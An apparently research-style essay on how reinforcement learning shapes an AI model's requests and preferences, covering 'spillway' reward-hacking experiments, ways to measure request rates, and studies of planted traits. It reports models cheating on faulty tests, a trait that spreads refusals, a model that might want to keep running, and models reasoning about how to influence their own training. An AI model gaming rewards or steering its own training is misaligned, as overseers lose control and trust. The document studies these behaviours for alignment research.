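Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further and proposes deliberately giving the model a desire for a high score. Flawed scoring sometimes rewards cheating, which could strengthen dangerous motives, such as a desire for long-term power. Training is meant to strengthen the safer desire for a high score instead, because that desire is made prominent before reinforcement learning begins. The name comes from the channels that carry excess water safely past a dam.

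The intended motive is to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers state. Once the model is in use, the developers tell it that its score will be 1 whatever it does, so its other motives should then determine its behavior. This grant involves no weight update, so it can't reinforce anything. It works only if the model believes the developers and cheats because it wants the score. A model that has learned a particular cheat as a reflex would keep cheating. Two other risks acknowledged in the proposal are that the new motive might crowd out better ones and that a satisfied model might stop using abilities it learned in pursuit of a score.

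*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes the first tests, on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents about an AI with this motive, and on 200 worked examples in which the AI was told that its want was unsatisfied and decided to cheat. They then trained the model with GRPO on 93 coding problems, each with one faulty test, so that the model could earn the reward only by cheating. Finally, they told the model that its want was satisfied and gave it ten new problems.

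| Training | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and worked examples | about 10% |
| Spillway documents only | about 100% |
| Best general permission to cheat during training | about 50% |
| Instructions for the specific cheat during training | about 0% |

The last two rows used inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed or requested, so that it doesn't learn to cheat uninvited. Those models had no preparation before GRPO, so the comparison favours the spillway. The specific instructions did best, but a developer who already knows the cheat could usually detect and penalise it instead. The worked examples also benefited from knowing the cheat in advance, since they showed the one that the problems later rewarded.

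The researchers suggest a less interesting explanation for the 10%. After the worked examples, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when told its want was unsatisfied, and almost never when told it was satisfied. That left less cheating for the model to learn during GRPO, so less could spread to the final test. But some of their 95 runs don't fit this explanation.

The model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests when told that its want was unsatisfied. An honest solution would have earned the same score, so a model that only wanted the score had no reason to cheat. The model may instead have learned to cheat whenever the prompt described its want as unsatisfied. If so, the final test measured its response to the prompt's wording rather than the effect of granting a want.

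## Measuring the request rate and judging what it says about the preference

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that granted a model's requests throughout a reinforcement learning run and then measured whether the model asked more often. The nearest evidence comes from tool calls, coin-toss rewards and traits that researchers planted. Mallen's trial for Redwood Research consisted of two conversations with a finished model. Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave existing models a way to leave conversations and found that many used it, but they didn't train the models on the outcome.

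A developer could fill this gap with an ordinary training run, good records and some extra rollouts.

### Logging requests and comparing them within prompts

For each rollout, the log should record the prompt, whether the model asked, whether the environment granted the request, and the reward. Requests and grants need separate entries because a tool can time out even when the policy is to grant every request. The log should also mark rollouts that reached the same decision point and didn't ask, since these are compared with the rollouts that did.

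If the model decides at the start of the episode, the developer can compute the reward gap in each group g and average the gaps with weights of q(1 − q), where q is the share of the group that asked:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\sum_g q_g(1-q_g)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{ask},g}-\bar r_{\text{not},g}\big)}{\sum_g q_g(1-q_g)}$$

The numerator is the total push that a group-mean baseline puts on the request. Groups in which all or none of the rollouts contain the request have a weight of zero.

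Small gaps in pass rate take a lot of data to detect. Suppose half of the rollouts pass and asking raises the pass rate by five percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 450 groups of eight rollouts if the model asks half the time, 1,250 if it asks 90% of the time, and 11,000 if it asks 99% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) independently supports measuring this quantity. It shows that the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward determines whether training makes a model more or less agreeable. To a first approximation, the direction of this change depends on the difference between two mean rewards.

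Averaging over all tasks can give the wrong sign for the effect of asking on the pass rate. In the earlier example, the model asks on 10% of its attempts at the easy task and 80% of its attempts at the hard one. Suppose now that asking raises its pass rate from 90% to 95% on the easy task and from 20% to 30% on the hard one. If the developer pools equal numbers of attempts at both, 37% of the rollouts with a request pass, compared with 77% of the others. Asking therefore appears to lower the pass rate by 40 points, even though it raises the pass rate on each task.

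The covariance between reward and asking is the sum of a within-prompt average, +0.010 in this example, and a between-prompt part, −0.109. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the same kind of split for grouped populations. The model doesn't choose which task it gets, so when it trains on its own fresh rollouts, only the within-prompt part contributes to the expected push. Training would therefore make this request more common, even though the pooled covariance is negative.

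### Branching the episode where the model asks

For a mid-episode request, such as the stuck model's request for a hint, the developer has to branch the episode just before the request and continue it both with and without the request.

Researchers already do this for other decisions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) clones the environment at each decision point, takes every permitted action for one turn, and lets the same frozen model continue from there. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks the episodes of coding agents. In one example, an agent repairing a numerical-precision bug read the test file at turn 3 and later passed the hidden tests. In the fork, it read the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance, and failed. The training method gives reading the test file an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, but the paper warns that a single pair of continuations doesn't establish what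 an action caused.

If hints are useless and a stuck coding model passes 20% of the time with or without them, there is still a 16% chance that the branch with the request passes and the other fails. If hints are good and raise the pass rate to 50%, that chance is 40%, and half of all pairs end in a tie. Detecting the difference reliably at one branch point takes about 36 continuations on each side. Running one pair from each of a hundred branch points is often more useful, because it estimates the average gap, which is what affects training, to within about 0.06.

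For the branch without a request, the developer can block the opening token of the request tool at that point and then let the model continue without restriction. The model should still be able to ask later, because the policy gradient compares asking now with not asking now, and both outcomes include what the model does afterwards.

Branching also works where the training groups provide no comparison. If the model asks in all eight rollouts, the reward gap in that group is undefined, but blocking a request still shows how the model would have done without it.

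### Refusing some requests at random

Even a well-measured gap combines the effect of the grant with the effect of having asked. To separate them, the developer needs to refuse some requests at random. Otherwise the refused episodes might be harder than the granted ones.

Suppose episodes without a request average 0.50, those with a refused request 0.54, and those with a granted request 0.60. The gap under a policy of always granting is 0.10. Of this, 0.06 comes from the extra hour and 0.04 from asking, perhaps because the model plans its work when it writes the request. If the environment grants a share g of requests, the gap becomes

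$$\Delta(g)=0.04+0.06\,g.$$

Training would therefore keep reinforcing this request even if the developer never granted it again, though at 40% of the strength. If the refused episodes averaged 0.50, the grant would account for the whole gap.

These refusals belong in a separate arm of the experiment, using either a frozen copy of the model or a separate training run, because in the main run they would change the gap that the developer is trying to measure. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) has a design that suits a frozen copy. It replays a logged search episode up to a chosen step, deletes one of the ten documents that the search returned, and lets the agent continue. The developer could similarly replay an episode up to the model's request and replace "extension granted" with "extension refused".

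A model that has only ever received grants may handle its first refusal badly, for instance by repeating the request until time runs out. The refused episodes would then score too low and make the grant look more valuable than it is. Training with random refusals avoids this because the model gets used to them, but it requires a separate run.

### Following the request from one checkpoint to the next

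The developer can use the reward gap to predict how training should change the probability of the request. They can check the prediction by measuring that probability at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on prompts that are not in the training set.

Held-out prompts matter because an update on one prompt can change the model's output on others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses this effect. Part of the change depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts are. These were often similar even for unrelated samples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When no two representations point in opposing directions, this part of a positive update raises the sampled token more than any other token in any new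 context. Reinforcing "I need more time" in one task can therefore make the phrase more likely in tasks where the model never asked for more time.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide the closest existing method. They track traits that the reward doesn't target, using an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be read from the output, such as whether it contains a request, the change in its average level T over one update is

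$$\Delta T=\text{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Here s is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If the request rate goes from 50% to 53%, outputs with a request have an average ω of 1.06 and the others average 0.94, which gives a covariance of 0.03. The researchers sample outputs from one checkpoint, compute their log-probabilities under that checkpoint and the next, and take the covariance. They compare the running total of these covariances with a direct count from fresh samples.

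They tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each setting had three seeds and 100 updates, with sixteen new questions per update and eight responses to each.

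The researchers then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Those from the 10% and 25% settings had almost no tendency to follow them, as did a control trained without suggestions. Following a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing among four options. The covariance estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every setting.

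In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues also used the method to predict changes in fifteen features of another Qwen model's internal activity over twenty updates. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy continued to improve after that. A developer who measures the request rate only at the start and end of a run could easily miss when it changed.

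The equation is an identity, so the close match shows the sampling was good enough. The equation doesn't explain why a trait changed, and Soubki and colleagues say it can't forecast the rest of a run. It is still useful here because the ratio ω comes from the real checkpoints and so reflects the effects of clipping, KL penalties, momentum and shared weights. If the request becomes steadily more likely on held-out prompts while the reward gap is zero, one of these is probably the cause.

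For long episodes, the ratio for a whole transcript would be very noisy. It is simpler to save a few hundred texts that end just before a possible request, and record the probability of the request tool's opening token at each checkpoint. This also works for requests too rare to count. But the saved texts go out of date. A model that no longer gets stuck may still ask for a hint in every saved text that ends at a stuck point, while hardly ever asking in new rollouts, so the developer should report both the probability on the saved texts and the request rate in new rollouts.

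### Repeating the run and reading the result

The developer can't tell from one run whether a change in the request rate is systematic or due to chance, so they should repeat the run from the same starting model with different random seeds. If the request has no effect on the score and the training recipe has no bias, the rate should be about equally likely to rise or fall in each run. The chance that it moves in the same direction in all of eight runs is then under 1%.

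| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Positive gap within prompts, and asking rises across seeds | The request helps the score and training reinforces it |
| Gap near zero, and seeds move in different directions | Chance |
| Gap near zero, but seeds move the same way | A bias in the recipe, or a push that spread from other text |
| Positive gap, but granted and refused requests score alike | Asking helps, and the grant adds nothing |
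| Branching shows a negative gap, but asking stays near 100% | The training groups contain too few rollouts without the request |
| Asking falls in new rollouts but not at the saved points | The model reaches those points less often |

Adding an arm with random rewards would help with the third row, because any change in the request rate that recurs across seeds in that arm must come from the training recipe.

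### Planting a harmless trait

Geodesic's proposed experiment would test the case where the request has no effect on the score. Researchers would plant a habit in the model, such as calling software bugs goblins in its written reasoning or expressing an emotion when a task is hard, by fine-tuning it on worked examples that display the habit. They could vary the share of examples that contain the habit and plot its rate after reinforcement learning against its initial rate.

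A request fits this design well. The examples could show the coding model asking for a small donation to charity and the developer paying after the tests have run. If separate parts of the model control the request and the quality of the code, the final rate should on average equal the initial rate. If the request is part of a whole style of working, the curve should bend, and common requests should become more common once the model succeeds more often than it fails.

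Geodesic also suggests instilling the habit on one task and then training on another. It further suggests studying how much the final habits differ between runs from the same starting point. If the first few updates largely determine the outcome, developers might discard runs that begin badly.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Researchers fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, then trained it with rewards for correct answers. In the arm where nothing protected the language, the model reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time after training, slightly more often than before. The training was strong enough to change other things, since in the main arm it cut a fault in the answer format from 24.1% to 2.5%. In an arm with random rewards, no measure changed.

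This is encouraging but limited evidence that a neutral habit will persist, because the habit began at about 98%. At that rate, few groups contain both kinds of rollout, so even a real reward gap would have changed the habit slowly. A habit that starts at 50% would be a much harder test.

### What the rare-action study suggests about rare requests

The puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues provide further evidence about rare requests. In these games, a locked chest usually opens with a key but occasionally needs a hammer.

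The researchers wrote all of the training data themselves, so they knew exactly what an ideal player would believe. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after it fails twice and 87% after it fails three times. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice once that probability exceeds about 44%.

Before reinforcement learning, the models divided their choices in roughly these proportions, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards the figures were 10% and 77%, so the models had moved towards whichever tool was the better choice at that point. They did not favour the familiar key for having been right more often overall.

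The researchers then made the switch to the hammer rarer in the original games, and the results became mostly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned the general skill of trying the other tool after a failure.

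Some runs never learned the switch, partly because they had too little training. In those runs, the hammer's small probability fell by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch even when it had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions.

For n groups of size G, the expected number of successful groups, which gave even odds at about 35, is

$$D=n\left[1-(1-w)^G\right],$$

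where w is the chance that a single attempt switches and wins. Counting attempts predicted the results less well, because a second winner in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16, nine of ten runs learned the switch, but with the same number in groups of 256, only one did. Showing the 400 problems from those large groups eight times each, instead of once, raised this to ten of ten. Fresh starts were wasteful. One long run succeeded for nine of ten seeds, while splitting its budget into eight restarts succeeded for only three.

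The count remained the best predictor when the researchers changed the optimiser, learning rate, model size or form of GRPO, but the threshold moved. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, raised the threshold by about half. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled it.

If the coding model's request for a hint is as rare as the earlier one-in-a-thousand request, and also leads to success half the time, a run with 1,000 groups of eight stuck episodes would contain about four groups in which a request led to success. The fitted curve gives a 2% to 3% chance that requesting hints becomes a habit. The developer could grant every hint, see the request disappear, and wrongly conclude that hints don't help. Branching would show the benefit directly, because it doesn't depend on how often the model asks.

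Near the threshold, two runs with the same setup can end differently, with the model asking almost always in one and almost never in the other. A reinforced request may also appear on tasks where the model never made it during training, if the model has learned to ask for help when stuck. A developer who worries about requests should therefore check for them well outside the tasks where granting them increased reward.

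The threshold of 35 won't transfer directly to a large model. The models in these experiments had at most 85 million parameters and played templated games, and the researchers tested only variants of GRPO. The count is also based on the assumption that the rare action causes the win. A useless request can appear in many successful groups without being reinforced.

### Whether the request rate tracks the preference

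A developer may care more about a model's preferences than about how often it makes requests. A preference can mean a tendency to choose something when it is available, whether or not the model ever asks for it. The push we calculate is on the request, and the preference behind it can change differently.

Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob shows how. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions and fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 1,500 transcripts from two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each begins by giving a name. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

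The researchers then ran GRPO on questions with label A only. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, yet the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob.

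The name "Alice" spread because answers that used it earned more reward. Under label A, answers that began with "I am Alice" were often correct, while those that began with "I am Bob" were refusals. The spread therefore doesn't depend on training amplifying the more common of two equally good strategies. The refusals under label B are more surprising, because training contained no questions with that label and so couldn't reward or penalise refusing them. They became universal because the character that answered correctly under label A also refused questions under label B.

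A preference could spread in the same way. Suppose a model has two styles of working, and the more careful one comes with a wish for the model to have a say in how people use its code. The careful style passes more tests, so training makes both the style and the wish more common. This can happen even if the training tasks offer no way to ask for a say. The log then contains no such requests, and training can't reinforce or discourage them directly. The developer might first see the request after deployment, when the model has someone to ask.

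This is an inference from a model that researchers built to have two neatly separated characters. The pattern also held in three other models, one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. It was less clean when the characters differed in the language they reasoned in rather than in name. A model trained as the character who reasons in Chinese sometimes went back to English under the other label. Ordinary preferences may be even less closely linked to the habits that earn reward.

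Geodesic's toy model illustrates the related point that reward can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. The model has one motive that usually fails at the task and two that succeed equally often, but one of the successful motives leads to bad behaviour outside training. Whatever the initial mix of the two, the success rate rises along the same curve. Only the behaviour outside training shows which motive took over. Likewise, two models could request an hour equally often, one because it wants to finish the job and the other because it wants to keep running.

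A preference can also change without any request if a language model does the scoring. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave a judge a persona with a particular preference, and the judge's scores passed that preference to the model being trained. The part of the reward that carried the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the total variance. When they removed that part, the transfer stopped, although the remaining reward still taught the model the required format.

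A request can likewise fade while the preference remains. If asking for an hour wastes time and lowers the score, training will make the model ask less, but the model may still choose the longer deadline when offered it. One study suggests that a trait's open expression can fall faster than the internal activity associated with it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a trait down ten generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The share of answers that openly expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, while a probe of the models' internal activity still read between 0.47 and 0.58 relative to the original teacher. The study used no reinforcement learning, and a probe reading isn't a preference, so this is only suggestive.

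Ensign and colleagues found many cases in which a model didn't refuse to continue a conversation but left it when it had a way out. Counting only refusals would have missed these cases. It is also possible to infer a preference that isn't there, because a request can persist after any reason for it is gone, as vestigial reasoning does.

### Testing the preference separately

The developer should therefore test for the preference directly, at the same checkpoints as the request and without using the results for training. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform them. They found stable preferences, including some for leisure that the models' training objectives don't explain, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

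The coding model could be offered a choice between two similar repairs, one with a thirty-minute deadline and one with an hour. Both should take about ten minutes, so that the longer deadline has no practical use. If the model prefers the hour more strongly after training than before, its preference has grown, regardless of how its request rate changed. If it prefers the hour only for long repairs, it probably values the time as a means to finish them.

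The wording and order of the options need to vary. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' stated preferences often matched their behavior, but more so for some models and conditions than others, and that responses were inconsistent when the researchers altered the set-up. Redwood Research also points out that some preferences, such as a wish for permanent storage of the model's weights, apply across all conversations. A developer either stores the weights or doesn't, so nobody can honestly run a long series of trials with different outcomes.

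Training can also change how much payment satisfies a model. Redwood Research warns that the extra training meant to restore a satisfied model's effort might leave the model dissatisfied with payments it used to accept. This change might not show up in the request rate, but a choice test with several sizes of payment could detect it.

To test whether a model asks because it expects a higher score, the developer could adapt OpenAI's method of fine-tuning two copies on documents that imply opposite things about the grader. One copy would learn that graders like requests for more time, and the other that graders dislike them. If the first copy asks much more often, the model is asking at least partly to raise its score. OpenAI changes the models' beliefs by fine-tuning because a model may distrust claims in its prompt.

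The calculation also assumes that a model doesn't choose its answers to influence its own training. But in late 2026, Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reported occasional reasoning about such influence, and Anthropic described an episode of it in Claude Mythos 5.2.
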